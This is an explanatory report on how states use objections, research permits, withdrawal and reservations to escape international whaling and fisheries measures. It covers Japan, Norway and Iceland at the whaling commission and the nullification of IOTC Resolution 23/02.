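The best explanation is that Japan depended on fishing in American waters and Norway did not. In July 1985, Per Tresselt, Norway's whaling commissioner, told a US diplomat in Oslo that the "Japanese model" did not suit Norway because its situation was too different. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Norway to the Department of State* notes that Norway had not fished in American waters, so the automatic penalty could not hurt it.

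The Soviet Union fits this explanation less well. The United States certified it in April 1985 and halved its fishing allocation. The Soviet Union stopped commercial whaling two years later but never withdrew its objection, so losing access to fish was evidently not enough to make every government give up its right to resume. Japan was also offered several more seasons of whaling if it agreed to withdraw its objection.

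The value of trade explains less of the difference between Japan and Norway, because both faced a possible embargo, but it may explain Norway's suspension of whaling. In 1985 Tresselt had said that the prime minister, Kåre Willoch, would not give in to outside pressure on a matter of principle, but the suspension came within weeks of certification in 1986. By 1993 three certifications had passed without an embargo, so Norway had much less reason to take a fourth seriously.

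Alliance politics cannot explain why only Japan gave way, since both countries were American allies. It may help explain why presidents spared them an embargo. Tresselt warned that Norway would be concerned if the United States treated a close ally more harshly than the Soviet Union. But a president could have other reasons to avoid an embargo. Reagan also declined to ban Soviet fish products, and Larson reports that he argued a ban would not change the Soviet objection and would eliminate American jobs in a joint fishing venture.

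*Save the whales! Did Clinton sell out whales to sell missiles?* (1994), an article in the campaign newspaper Animal People, suggests a more specific motive, a $625 million sale of missiles to Norway. The article appeared while groups were still lobbying Clinton for sanctions, and it shows at most a possible conflict of interest.

Domestic support for whaling does not clearly explain the difference either. Japan withdrew its objection even though its whaling industry had pleaded with the government for three years not to close it down. In 1985, some Norwegian politicians privately told American diplomats that Norway would eventually phase out whaling. Domestic support was not obviously stronger in Norway than in Japan in the mid-1980s, though it may have mattered more later, when Norway decided to resume whaling.

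### Is it legitimate to punish a lawful objector?

The United States accepted that Japan and Norway had properly used their right to object. Japan's whaling and fishing associations argued in court that sanctions against a member with a valid objection violated international law. The appeals court rejected this argument in a footnote, saying that the convention does not prohibit members from "acting unilaterally to force an objecting member" to comply, as quoted in a law journal's note on the case, *American Cetacean Society v. Baldrige* (1986).

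The Department of Justice similarly argued that Congress could recognise a treaty right and still attach adverse consequences to its use, as it had done since the salmon dispute. On this view, an objection frees a state from the legal duty to obey a measure but does not oblige other states to keep granting it favours. The argument is most convincing for the fishing allocations, because the United States was sharing surplus fish from waters it controlled.

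It is less convincing for an import ban, where the United States had its own trade obligations. Tresselt doubted that a ban on Norwegian fish would be consistent with GATT. Hawes (2015), in *Norwegian Whaling and the Pelly Amendment*, assessed such a ban under GATT and called the ban a misguided attempt at conservation. The appeals court's answer does not settle whether a ban would violate GATT, since the whaling convention may permit pressure that a trade agreement forbids.

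Critics also questioned whether the United States was a fair judge. Sumi, a Japanese professor of international law, thought the sanctions were of "dubious legality" and objected that the moratorium covered the abundant minke whale but not the endangered bowhead, which indigenous Alaskans hunted. The Commission had approved a quota for the bowhead hunt, so it was lawful too, and the comparison shows how much depended on the US government's view of which lawful whaling deserved punishment.

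If Gambell is correct that governments would not have approved the convention without an escape clause, punishing its use also undermines the terms on which they joined. Supporters of sanctions can answer that the clause freed governments only from a legal obligation and did not protect them from other states' reactions. That is a sound reading of the convention, but it makes the right to object most valuable to states that other members cannot punish without too much harm to themselves, or have no means of punishing.

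## How did Japan go on whaling without an objection, and why did it leave the Commission?

Japan went on whaling under research permits, which any member of the whaling convention can issue to its own nationals. It left the Commission in 2019, after the International Court of Justice ruled against its main research programme and the other members voted down its plan to bring back commercial whaling.

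### What Article VIII permits

Article VIII of the convention allows a government to authorise its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Whaling that meets this condition is exempt from the rest of the convention, including the moratorium. The government chooses the number of whales and the other conditions of the permit. It must report the permit to the Commission, and the Schedule requires it to submit the proposal beforehand to the Scientific Committee, which can comment on the proposal but cannot refuse it.

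The article also allows the sale of the meat. A research fleet can therefore supply the same market as a commercial fleet and use the income to pay for its voyages.

Unlike the right to object, Article VIII has no deadline. Japan could use it after withdrawing its objection, and Iceland, which had never objected to the moratorium, used it too. But the whaling must have a scientific purpose, and until 2014 the International Court of Justice had never examined whether a permit met that condition.

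### Japan's two Antarctic programmes

Japan began its first Antarctic programme, JARPA, in the season after it withdrew its objection. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of its judgment, *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), Japan said it wanted to estimate the number of minke whales in the southern hemisphere and so help settle the dispute over the moratorium. It first proposed to kill 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year, then dropped the sperm whales and reduced the minke figure to 300. It raised that figure to about 400 in 1995. Over the programme's 18 years, Japan's whalers killed more than 6,700 minke whales.

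Japan began JARPA II in 2005 without waiting for the Scientific Committee to finish reviewing the results of the first programme. It doubled the annual target to about 850 minke whales, added 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks, and set no end date.

The fleet reached the minke target only once, in the first season, when it killed 853 minkes. It killed about 450 in each of the next several seasons and 103 in 2012/13. In seven seasons it killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks.

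### The 2014 judgment

Australia was able to sue Japan in May 2010 because both countries had already accepted the Court's jurisdiction through general declarations. Australia argued that JARPA II was not scientific research in the sense of Article VIII and that Japan was therefore breaking three rules in the Schedule: the moratorium, the ban on using factory ships for any species except minke whales, and the ban on commercial whaling in the Southern Ocean Sanctuary.

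If Japan had kept its objection to the moratorium, it could have hunted Antarctic minke whales without calling the hunt research. Neither of the other two rules would have stopped it. The factory-ship ban does not cover minke whales, and Japan had objected to the sanctuary and never withdrawn that objection.

The Court first held that a government's own view could not settle whether its whaling was for scientific research. It then asked two questions:

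1. Does the programme involve scientific research?
2. Are its design and implementation reasonable in relation to its stated objectives, given that it kills whales?

Australia had proposed four criteria for scientific research, including peer review and the use of lethal methods only where no others would work. The Court did not adopt them, define scientific research itself, judge the merit of Japan's objectives, or ask what Japanese officials privately wanted. It accepted that a government could sell the meat to fund research, but the government could not raise money by killing more whales than the research reasonably required.

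JARPA II passed the first part of the test and failed the second. The Court found that its objectives overlapped considerably with those of the earlier programme, which had needed about half as many minke whales. By Japan's own calculations, the samples of fin whales and humpbacks were too small to provide the information it wanted. The Court saw no evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. For years Japan had also caught far fewer whales than its targets without changing them, while saying that the smaller catches could still give meaningful results. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither related to the programme's objectives.

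The judges decided by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside Article VIII and that Japan had broken all three rules. They ordered Japan to revoke the permits and issue no more for JARPA II. They also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met its duty to submit the programme for scientific review.

Judge Hisashi Owada, one of the four dissenters, traced the case to a disagreement about the convention. Australia and the intervener, New Zealand, thought it should be interpreted in light of how attitudes to whaling had changed since 1946. Japan regarded it as a treaty for managing a fishery, and Owada agreed that it should essentially remain one. The majority avoided choosing between these views by considering only whether the programme's design matched its stated aims.

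This made the judgment easier to defend but also easier to comply with. The Court did not consider lethal research unreasonable in itself, so Japan could try again with a smaller sample and a better explanation.

### What Japan did after the judgment

Japan ended JARPA II and sent no whalers to the Antarctic in the 2014/15 season. It designed a new programme, NEWREP-A, and the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Whaling Affairs* lists its plans and revisions. In 2015, an expert panel of the Commission's Scientific Committee concluded that the proposal did not demonstrate a need to kill whales. Japan replied to the panel's criticisms and went ahead, killing 333 minke whales in each season from 2015/16.

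The judgment led Japan to cut its self-imposed target to less than 40 per cent of the old one, but the new target was still more than three times the catch of 2012/13, a poor season.

In October 2015 Japan also changed its declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about the living resources of the sea, which made another lawsuit of this kind much harder. This was also an opt-out, but from the Court's jurisdiction rather than from a measure.

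### The failed proposal of 2018

In September 2018, at the Commission's meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil, Japan proposed a package of reforms called *The Way Forward of the IWC*. Under the proposal, the Commission would have set up a committee on sustainable whaling, allowed catch limits for abundant stocks, and begun to make the Schedule easier to amend. The members rejected it by 41 votes to 27, with 2 abstentions. A change to the Schedule would have needed 51 of those 68 votes. At the same meeting, a majority adopted a declaration that commercial whaling was no longer necessary.

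The Government of Japan's *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020) gives this defeat as the reason for leaving. Japan said it had offered a substantial compromise so that members with different views could coexist, but had met a "zero tolerance" position towards whaling. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Agriculture, Fisheries and Forest* adds that the Commission had ignored one of the convention's stated purposes, the orderly development of the whaling industry.

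The second complaint has some basis, since that purpose is in the convention's preamble. But the Commission had promised only to consider new catch limits, and Japan could not win even a simple majority for its plan.

Japan gave notice on 26 December 2018 that it was leaving, six days before the annual deadline. No other member had to agree. Its membership ended on 30 June 2019, and its whalers resumed commercial hunting the next day. Japan did not mention the 2014 judgment in its statement, but the judgment had made research whaling a less secure substitute for a commercial hunt, which probably made leaving more attractive.

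### Japan's quotas and catches since 2019

The Japanese government sets its catch limits with the Revised Management Procedure, a method from the Scientific Committee that Norway also uses. It then subtracts an allowance for whales that die in fishing nets. The figures below are from the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Initial allocations of TAC for 2026*. The quotas for 2025 include 40 Bryde's whales that the government at first held in reserve.

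| Species | Quota 2025 | Catch 2025 | Quota 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minke whale | 144 | 88 | 145 |
| Bryde's whale | 153 | 143 | 153 |
| Sei whale | 56 | 35 | 56 |
| Fin whale | 60 | 60 | 58 |
| Total | 413 | 326 | 412 |

Whalers based at coastal stations catch the minke whales. A factory ship takes the other three species, as the Government of Japan's *日本の大型鯨類調査についての進捗報告*, its progress report on large whales, shows for 2025. KBC's *世界唯一の捕鯨母船「関鯨丸」博多港初入港* (2026), a report by a Japanese broadcaster, describes the new ship as the only whaling factory ship in the world and says it caught 70 whales, including Bryde's and fin whales, on its voyage before August 2026.

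When Japan left the Commission, it said it would hunt only minke, Bryde's and sei whales, whose populations the Scientific Committee had assessed as abundant. It added fin whales on 31 July 2024. The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Japan's continued cooperation with the IWC after its withdrawal from the ICRW* says that Japanese scientists calculated the fin whale catch limit and that a panel of foreign scientists, all members of the Scientific Committee, reviewed it. The panel recommended reviewing the limit again within four years.

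Japan justified the addition by citing food and tradition. Chief Cabinet Secretary Yoshimasa Hayashi called whales "important food resources" that people should use sustainably, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

At the end of 2024, Japan raised its catch limit for sei whales from 25 to 56 but lowered the limit for Bryde's whales from 187 to 154. This suggests that the procedure has some effect on the numbers. Even so, the government chose the species and the reviewers, and no other state can overrule its decision.

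### What Japan gained and what it gave up

Japan gained the right to hunt openly for meat. Its whalers no longer have to follow a research plan, and the government no longer has to justify its sample sizes or show that killing whales will answer a scientific question.

In return, Japan gave up whaling in the Antarctic. Article VIII's exemption for research whaling covers only members, so Japan ended its lethal research there and in the North Pacific when it left. It still sends ships south, but in the 2025/26 season their crews counted whales, took small tissue samples and fitted satellite tags to 14 fin whales and 10 Antarctic minke whales. Japanese whalers killed 326 whales in all in 2025, slightly fewer than the 333 they had killed each season in the Antarctic alone under the last research programme.

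Japan also lost its vote in the Commission, where it had been one of the largest supporters of whaling and could help block changes to the Schedule. It can still attend the Scientific Committee as an observer, and it continues to provide data and a ship for joint surveys in the North Pacific.

This may have been a reasonable exchange for the Japanese government. The Antarctic hunt was far from home and had led to a lawsuit and clashes with protesters at sea, whereas Japan needs nobody's permission to hunt whales in its own waters. Opponents of whaling also gained, because Japan stopped killing whales in the Antarctic and the moratorium stayed in place.

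### Did Japan tie its own hands?

Japan is arguably less free now than it was as a member. Article VIII of the convention gave it an explicit right to kill whales for research anywhere, including on the high seas. It must now rely on the general law of the sea, which gives a coastal state rights over the living resources within 200 nautical miles of its coast but gives much less support for whaling beyond that.

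Leaving the whaling convention also did not release Japan from its duty to work through the appropriate international organisations on whales. That duty, which critics have invoked against Norway, comes from Article 65 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, to which Japan is a party. Article 120 extends it to the high seas.

Japan can point to its surveys, the data it provides and its place as an observer on the Scientific Committee as evidence that it cooperates. Other governments want more, and in 2024 the Commission passed a resolution, proposed by the European Union, reminding governments of their duty under the law of the sea to cooperate with the Commission. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*, the vote was 37 to 12. Norway voted against and Iceland abstained. The resolution is not binding,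 and it does not settle whether a country can satisfy Article 65 as an observer.

Where Japan hunts also affects who could challenge it. The Convention on the Law of the Sea makes dispute settlement compulsory, but a coastal state can refuse it in disputes over its rights to living resources in its own 200-mile zone. If Japan hunted on the high seas, it would lose that protection, and another party to the convention could take it to arbitration. Japan would then have to explain how it was working through the Commission after leaving it.

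The argument is sound, but Japan is not bound permanently. Its decision to limit whaling to its own waters also rests on a government statement of December 2018, which a later government could revise. Japan could also rejoin the Commission and use Article VIII again. Iceland had already rejoined while refusing the moratorium.

### Iceland's exit and return

Iceland voted against the moratorium in 1982 but did not object before the deadline. It hunted under research permits until 1989 and left the Commission in 1992.

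States make reservations when they join a treaty, so leaving and rejoining gave Iceland a second chance to refuse the moratorium. Its first attempt failed in 2001, when the majority rejected the reservation and treated Iceland as an observer. Iceland tried again in October 2002 with a softer reservation that promised no commercial whaling before 2006, and none after that while talks on inspection and enforcement were making progress. The Commission accepted its membership at a special meeting by 19 votes to 18.

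More than a dozen governments, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany, lodged protests against the reservation. They disagreed about its legal effect, and in practice the protests changed little. Iceland takes part as a member, and it resumed commercial whaling in October 2006, the year the talks failed.

The protesters had a serious point, because the deadline in Article V means little if any member can leave for a while and return with a reservation. Supporters of Iceland could reply that if it had stayed outside the convention, it would not have had to observe any of the Schedule. The Commission's members divided almost evenly on the question, with a majority of one vote, and no court has since ruled on it.

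Iceland's hunt now depends on a single company, Hvalur. It has two catcher boats and about 150 seasonal employees, according to the Reuters report *Iceland's Last Whaling Company Shrugs Off Threat Of Permanent Ban* (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2026). Fin whaling resumed in June 2026 under a quota of 150 whales. Sing Tao Daily's *冰島捕鯨季受惡劣天氣影響，至今已捕獲90頭長鬚鯨難達配額* (2026) reports that the company had caught 90 by 20 September and did not expect to fill the quota, because bad weather had kept its boats in port for more than 20 days.

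This may be one of Iceland's last whaling seasons. The government, which has a majority in parliament, has announced a bill for February 2027 that will include "a permanent ban on whaling", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iceland to Push Whaling Ban, Leaving Norway and Japan Isolated* (2026). Kristján Loftsson, who runs Hvalur, told Reuters that parliament had discussed such bills before and "every time it ended in nothing". One such bill, in October 2023, failed to become law. In a poll reported in June 2026, 41 per cent of Icelanders opposed whaling, a third supported it and the rest were neutral.

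A ban under Icelandic law would not by itself remove the reservation. Unless Iceland also withdrew the reservation, a later parliament could repeal the ban and the country could start whaling again without asking the Commission, as Norway did in 1993.

### The 2026 meeting in Hobart

Supporters of whaling have also kept trying to change the Commission from within. At the 2024 meeting in Lima, Antigua and Barbuda, which does not hunt whales commercially, proposed a text on the orderly development of the whaling industry. It withdrew the text but promised to pursue the matter in Australia two years later, according to The Tico Times' *Global Whaling Ban Stays in Place After IWC Meeting* (2024).

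A new draft resolution at the Commission's 70th meeting, held in Hobart from 27 September to 2 October 2026, called for talks on the "sustainable use of whale resources" and set out a path back to commercial whaling. Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo co-sponsored it. Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that Grenada, which was not a sponsor, withdrew the text on the last day. The moratorium therefore stands, and no vote showed how much support the proposal had.

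Adopting the resolution would not have ended the moratorium, because that takes three quarters of the votes, or 67 if all 89 members voted for or against. Some new restrictions need the same majority, which helps the moratorium's opponents block them. A proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic failed in Hobart, as it had at several earlier meetings.

Japan can no longer vote in these disputes. Leaving was a mistake if it wanted the moratorium lifted for everyone, but if it mainly wanted to hunt whales itself, it already has what the sponsors in Hobart were asking for.

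### Does closing one way out open another?

Japan's history suggests that a country that loses one way around a whaling ban may look for another. Japan withdrew its objection under American pressure and turned to research permits. When the Court limited those, Japan redesigned its research and later withdrew from the treaty. Iceland missed its chance to object, so it used research permits, then withdrawal and finally a reservation. EIA counts more than 44,000 whales killed since 1986 by Japan, Norway and Iceland under research permits, objections and a reservation, and, in Japan's case, outside the Commission.

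But most of the states that opposed the moratorium did not behave like this. Seven voted against it in 1982: Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union. Peru soon withdrew its objection. The Soviet Union kept its objection but stopped commercial whaling in 1987. Brazil and South Korea never objected. Brazil ended its hunt after the 1985 season. South Korea killed some minke whales under a research permit in 1986, then stopped, and in 2012 it dropped a plan to start again after other governments protested.

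All four could have used Article VIII or left the convention, so having a way out does not explain why a state keeps whaling. Its government must also want to continue badly enough to accept the consequences, which differ by route. Japan's years of effort to change the Commission's rules and its support for the industry at home are evidence of that determination. Such separate evidence is needed because it would be circular to call a state determined only because it found another way out.

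Removing one opt-out can still reduce the harm, even if the state finds another way to avoid the rule. Japan killed 5,519 whales under its objection in about three years. In 2025 it killed 326, all in its own waters.

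## How do objections work in fisheries commissions, and when do they void a measure for everyone?

An objection normally frees only the member that lodges it. But under the treaties of five fisheries commissions, a measure loses its binding force for every member if enough of them object. The first such nullification came in August 2023, when 11 of the 30 members of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) objected to limits on floating devices that attract tuna.

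### Voting and objection rules compared

Eight of the sixteen bodies under the UN Fish Stocks Agreement decide only by consensus. In one of them, the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission, even a member that missed the meeting can void a decision for everyone by replying, within 30 days of hearing of it, that it cannot join the consensus. The treaty text appears in *The misuse of objections and the impact on sustainable fisheries management* (2023), a report by the Global Tuna Alliance, the Tuna Protection Alliance and WWF, which want the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission to abolish its objection procedure.

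The other eight bodies can vote. The table compares six of them, using the treaty texts in that report and Schatz's comparison, which uses membership figures from 2024.

| Commission | Vote needed to adopt a measure | Right to object | Deadline, and extension after a first objection | Objections that void the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Ocean tuna (IOTC) | Two thirds | Yes | 120 days, then 60 | More than a third of members (11 of 30) |
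| Mediterranean (GFCM) | Two thirds | Yes | 120 days, then 60 | More than a third of members (8 of 23) |
| Atlantic tunas (ICCAT) | Simple majority or two thirds, depending on the origin of the proposal | Yes | Six months, then 60 days | A majority of members (27 of 52) |
| Northwest Atlantic (NAFO) | Two thirds | Yes | 60 days, then 20 | A majority of members (7 of 13) |
| Northeast Atlantic (NEAFC) | Two thirds | Yes | 50 days, then 40 | Three members (of 6) |
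| Western and Central Pacific tuna (WCPFC) | Consensus for total allowable catches, otherwise three quarters in each of two groups of members | No, but a member can request a review | 30 days to request a review | None |

The remaining two, for the North Pacific and the South Pacific, let members object but require them to give reasons and adopt an alternative measure. Neither treaty provides for voiding a measure for everyone.

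In the Atlantic tuna commission, a small group has to object twice. If fewer than a quarter of the members object, the commission notifies them that their objections have no effect, and they have 60 days to reaffirm them. In the Northwest Atlantic, a member can also leave a measure long after the deadline for objecting. Once the measure has been in force for a year, the member can give notice, and the measure stops binding it a year later. Other members can then leave immediately. These late exits do not count towards voiding the measure for everyone.

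Any member can object, even one that voted for the measure or has lost its vote by falling behind on its contributions. A state that cooperates with a commission without joining it cannot object, so, as Schatz points out, it may have to apply a measure that a full member has escaped.

### What one objection changes

If a measure replaces an older one, a member that objects to the new measure is still bound by the old one, as with the Antarctic whale limit of 1958. FAO's legal office advised the IOTC that this is the case because each measure is independent of the others, according to an IOTC review of objections (2026).

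An objection does not carry over to later measures, so a member that also opposes the replacement has to object again. Objecting also does not release a member from its obligations under other treaties. Parties to the Fish Stocks Agreement, for example, must still manage stocks cautiously when the science is uncertain.

Repeated objections can leave several versions of a measure in force at once. From December 2021, when the newest version took effect, the IOTC had three plans for yellowfin tuna, with different catch limits:

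- The 2018 plan bound India, which had objected to both later plans.
- The 2019 plan bound Iran, Madagascar, Oman and Somalia, which had objected to the 2021 plan.
- The 2021 plan bound the other members, eventually including Indonesia, which had at first objected to it.

The last plan still did not apply to the five objectors at the end of 2025 (IOTC, 2025). Global Tuna Alliance, Tuna Protection Alliance and WWF estimated in 2023 that catches under this arrangement could reach about 440,000 tonnes a year. The largest sustainable catch was then estimated at 401,000 tonnes, and the three groups expected the stock to shrink.

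The catch in 2024 was higher still, at 489,742 tonnes, while that year's stock assessment put the sustainable catch at about 421,000 tonnes. The groups were therefore right that catches would be too high. But the assessment also found that yellowfin was not overfished, so the decline they predicted had not appeared by then. Scientists still expect the spawning stock to fall if catches stay above the sustainable level.

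The right to object also affects measures that never reach a vote. In the IOTC, the EU withdrew a proposal on boarding and inspecting ships on the high seas after China said it would object. A proposal on skipjack tuna failed mainly because some members had said they would object to any cuts. SeafoodSource's *Several countries submit objections to IOTC dFAD ban exempting them from rule* explains that fisheries commissions usually look for unanimous agreement even when they can vote, because a member that loses the vote can opt out. Seeking unanimity often weakens the measures they adopt. Counting formal objections therefore understates the influence the right gives reluctant members.

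### Extended deadlines

As under the whaling convention, a first objection postpones the measure for everyone and gives the objector's competitors time to object too. Under some treaties, further objections can extend the period again, which FAO calls "leap-frogging". FAO estimated that the whole procedure could last 180 to 200 days in the IOTC and eight months or longer in the Atlantic tuna commission, which is a long time for a catch limit meant to apply for a year.

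Where the treaty lets enough objections void a measure for everyone, each new objection exempts one more member and brings the measure closer to failing altogether.

### Resolution 23/02, the first measure to be nullified

Tuna gather under floating objects, so fishing companies release rafts, called drifting fish-aggregating devices, and track them with satellite buoys. A ship can then surround the fish with a purse seine, a large net that closes at the bottom. The method is efficient, but it also catches young tuna and other species, and many devices are lost at sea.

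In February 2023 Indonesia and ten other coastal states proposed stricter limits, according to the Blue Marine Foundation, a conservation charity. Their proposal, Resolution 23/02, would have banned drifting devices for 72 days in 2024 and capped their number. It would also have limited each member to one supply vessel, a ship that supports the fishing fleet, by July 2024.

The IOTC adopted the measure by secret ballot, with 16 votes to 7 and one abstention. It needed two thirds of the 23 votes for or against, so it would have failed if one supporter had voted against it.

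Comoros objected first, which moved the measure's effective date to 8 August 2023, according to the IOTC's (2023) notice of the second objection, from Oman. Kenya, the Seychelles, the Philippines, the EU, France (a separate member for its overseas territories), Tanzania and Mauritius followed. Somalia and Yemen also objected but withdrew their objections before the deadline. IOTC notices show that Somalia did so within two weeks.

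The EU has some of the main fleets that use these devices. Agence Europe's *EU expected to object to February IOTC measures* reports that the EU's reasons for objecting were that some provisions were impossible to apply in practice and that others would place a disproportionate burden on purse-seine fleets without specific scientific advice to support them. The Blue Marine Foundation called the decision to object "irresponsible and indefensible".

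The IOTC had 30 members, so voiding Resolution 23/02 required objections from "more than one-third", or at least 11. Nine members had objected before the IOTC circulated two more objections, from Thailand and South Korea, on 8 August, the last possible day. Without either one, the resolution would not have been voided. The IOTC (2023) announced the same day that it would not become binding for any member.

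The extension was probably decisive. The original 120 days had ended on 9 June, and at least three of the eleven objections, from Mauritius, Thailand and South Korea, reached the other members after that date. Without the extension, these countries might have acted sooner, but they would have had less opportunity to see who else was objecting.

Only a few of the objectors had purse-seine fleets that used the devices. Schatz concludes that the objections nullified the measure only because members whose fleets it would not have affected also objected. Those members could not have been protecting their own fleets from the new limits, though they may have had other interests in the outcome.

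### What replaced it

After the nullification, the IOTC's 2019 measure on drifting devices stayed in force for everyone. Members that wanted the stricter limits could still have agreed to apply them among themselves. Such an agreement would have been a separate treaty, probably outside the commission's procedures for checking compliance. Schatz knows of no case of members of any fisheries commission making one.

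In 2024 the IOTC adopted Resolution 24/02. Only Oman objected, so it remained bound by the 2019 measure. The resolution includes a clause, taken from an EU proposal, that expressly supersedes Resolution 23/02. Schatz considers the clause unnecessary because nullification is permanent. If nullification were not permanent, a single member could withdraw its objection years later and revive a measure for all the non-objectors.

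Resolution 24/02 led to a register of drifting devices. According to the *Statement on the conclusion of the 30th session* by IPNLF, a foundation that promotes pole-and-line fishing, this was the first such register at any tuna commission. It was due to become mandatory in June 2026, but the members postponed this to 1 July to give operators more time for training.

IOTC members had still not settled how to apply some of the rules. The *Report of the 30th Session of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission* (2026) describes a dispute over whether a natural log counts as a device once a ship has attached a satellite buoy to it. Members also disagreed about whether ships must always report where they deactivate a buoy, so that the register can notify a coastal state when this happens in its waters.

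Nobody proposed new restrictions on drifting devices at that meeting, according to *Maldives chairs tuna commission, watches EU walk away with larger quota* (Moosa, 2026). Three years after the nullification, members could track the devices better, but supporters of the stricter limits had not tried again.

### Should a minority be able to void a measure?

Schatz argues that treaties should drop both nullification and unrestricted objections. Eleven objections ended Resolution 23/02, while an ordinary vote to revoke it would have needed two thirds of those voting, or 20 members if all 30 took part. Schatz thinks voiding a measure should take as many members as adopting it, or at least as many as could have blocked its adoption.

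The IOTC's threshold meets only the lower standard. The commissions for Atlantic tunas and the Northwest Atlantic require a majority, which is harder to reach but usually still fewer than the votes needed to revoke a measure.

A fixed number is the hardest threshold to defend, because the share of members it represents changes with the size of the commission. The Northeast Atlantic rule of three objections goes back to a 1959 treaty with 14 signatories. Three members were then less than a quarter of the total and could not have blocked a measure by voting against it. Several members later gave up their separate seats because the EU took over their fisheries policy, and three is now half of the membership.

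Defenders of nullification can reply that a measure rejected by the states it regulates would achieve little anyway, and may even do harm if the few members that obey it lose business to those that do not. The first point is largely true of Resolution 23/02. Schatz accepts that objections from the members whose fleets used the devices would by themselves have removed most of the resolution's practical effect.

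But this argument depends on which members object, and the treaty's rule is based on how many do. The objections from members without such fleets did not make the measure less effective. They only released members that had been willing to accept it. A count can also fail in the other direction, because a few objections can be enough to make a measure pointless. This happened to the Antarctic whale limit of 1958 once the five members with factory fleets there had objected, however many others remained bound.

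Schatz adds that members can revoke or change a measure by an ordinary vote if objections have made it useless. This would have been difficult in 2023, because the measure's supporters had enough votes to block its repeal. But those supporters were the members that would have remained bound, so there seems little reason for others to have decided for them that the measure was no longer worth keeping.

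### Counting catches instead of members

In May 2026 the IOTC adopted *Resolution 26/01 on Establishing Interim Catch Limits for Yellowfin Tuna* by 21 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. The resolution has its own nullification clause, in addition to the one in the treaty. It does not enter into force if the objecting members' catch limits add up to 15 per cent or more of the total allowable catch. That total is 436,867 tonnes a year for 2027 and 2028, so the threshold is about 65,500 tonnes.

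That total is almost 16,000 tonnes above the level the scientists advised but far below the 2024 catch. Several members hoped the measure would finally bring all yellowfin fleets under one set of limits.

India objected in July, and a notice from the IOTC (2026) moved the start date from 19 September to 18 November. In its letter, published in French in IOTC's *Objection de l’Inde aux Résolutions CTOI 26/01 et 26/02* (2026), India complained that its limit of 25,000 tonnes was more than 6,000 tonnes below its reported catch for 2024. Most other major fishing members had received limits above their reported catches for that year. India also argued that its fishery was mainly small-scale and supported poor coastal communities.

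Somalia objected two weeks later. In a letter circulated by the IOTC (2026), Somalia said that its 5,000-tonne limit was less than its small-scale fishers already caught and had no scientific basis.

These two objections do not void the measure, because the two limits total only 30,000 tonnes, or 6.9 per cent of the overall limit. But they prevent the single regime that was hoped for. By the reasoning of FAO's lawyers, the 2018 plan still binds India and the 2019 plan still binds Somalia, so three sets of yellowfin limits would again apply at once when the new measure takes effect.

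The measure also disadvantages members that object. Other members may not charter vessels to or from an objector or transfer part of their catch limits to it, and they should avoid exporting fishing vessels to it. Somalia protested that these clauses discourage members from using their treaty right to object. Japan, which had once objected to the whaling moratorium, wrote to the other members in August, in a letter circulated by the IOTC (2026). Japan said that they should respect the right to object, but that using it after long negotiations would "discourage compromise in future".

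The measure combines pressure on Oman with concessions to it. It restricts supply vessels for any member that objected to Resolution 24/02, which in practice means Oman. But it lets Oman register a second supply vessel again and gives it until the end of 2031 to bring its yellowfin catch down to its limit. The EU tuna industry, quoted by FiskerForum, said Oman had promised to withdraw its objection on drifting devices.

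The 15 per cent clause gives more weight to objectors with larger catches, so it is a better test of whether a measure can still work than a count of members. It also gives the largest fleets much more power. The EU's limit of 73,078 tonnes is 16.7 per cent of the total, so the EU could void the measure alone. Under the treaty's own clause, it would need nine other members to object too. Because India and Somalia have already objected, any one of the Maldives, Indonesia, Iran or the Seychelles could also void the measure by objecting.

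## What have objections done to fish stocks, and how have other members responded?

Objections have let fleets fish above agreed limits, but they explain only part of the decline of North Atlantic fish stocks. Off eastern Canada, European objections coincided with false catch reports, poor stock estimates and heavy fishing by Canada. In 1995 Canada responded by seizing a Spanish trawler on the high seas. In the Northeast Atlantic in 2026, the other members banned their own ships from helping Russian vessels that exceed a catch limit, even though the limit does not bind Russia.

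### The European Community's objections

The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) regulates fishing outside coastal states' 200-mile zones. Its area includes the parts of the Grand Banks, the fishing grounds off Newfoundland, that lie beyond Canada's zone.

Between 1985 and 1991 the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, lodged some 48 objections as it sought to exceed its NAFO quotas. *Canada, the European Union and Regional Fisheries Management in the North Atlantic*, by Franckx, Van den Bossche and VanderZwaag, takes this count from Canada's written pleading in a later court case against Spain. Canada had an interest in a high number, but objections are formal notices, so a false count would have been easy to expose.

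One reason the Community wanted more fish was that Spain and Portugal had joined it in 1986 with more fishing vessels than they had fish for. Other countries had shut Spain's long-distance fleet out of their waters as they claimed 200-mile zones, and the Community gave it few opportunities to fish in Community waters. Much of the surplus fleet went to fish off Canada. Objecting let the Community keep these vessels fishing there without breaking NAFO's rules.

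### The Greenland halibut quota for 1995

The dispute reached a crisis over Greenland halibut, a deep-water flatfish also called turbot. According to Canada's pleading, the Spanish catch rose from 13 tonnes in 1989 to more than 40,000 in 1994. NAFO then set a total allowable catch of 27,000 tonnes for 1995. The percentages below are from Franckx and colleagues, and the tonnages are calculated from them.

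| Claim on the 1995 catch | Share of the total | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's allocation | 60.37% | 16,300 |
| EU's allocation | 12.59% | 3,399 |
| Quota the EU set for itself after objecting | 69% | 18,630 |
| EU's quota after the settlement | About 19% | About 5,130 |

The EU accepted the total catch limit but objected to its share. Canada, Russia, Japan and the others kept their allocations, so if every member had caught what it claimed, the catch would have been about 42,000 tonnes, or 56 per cent above the limit.

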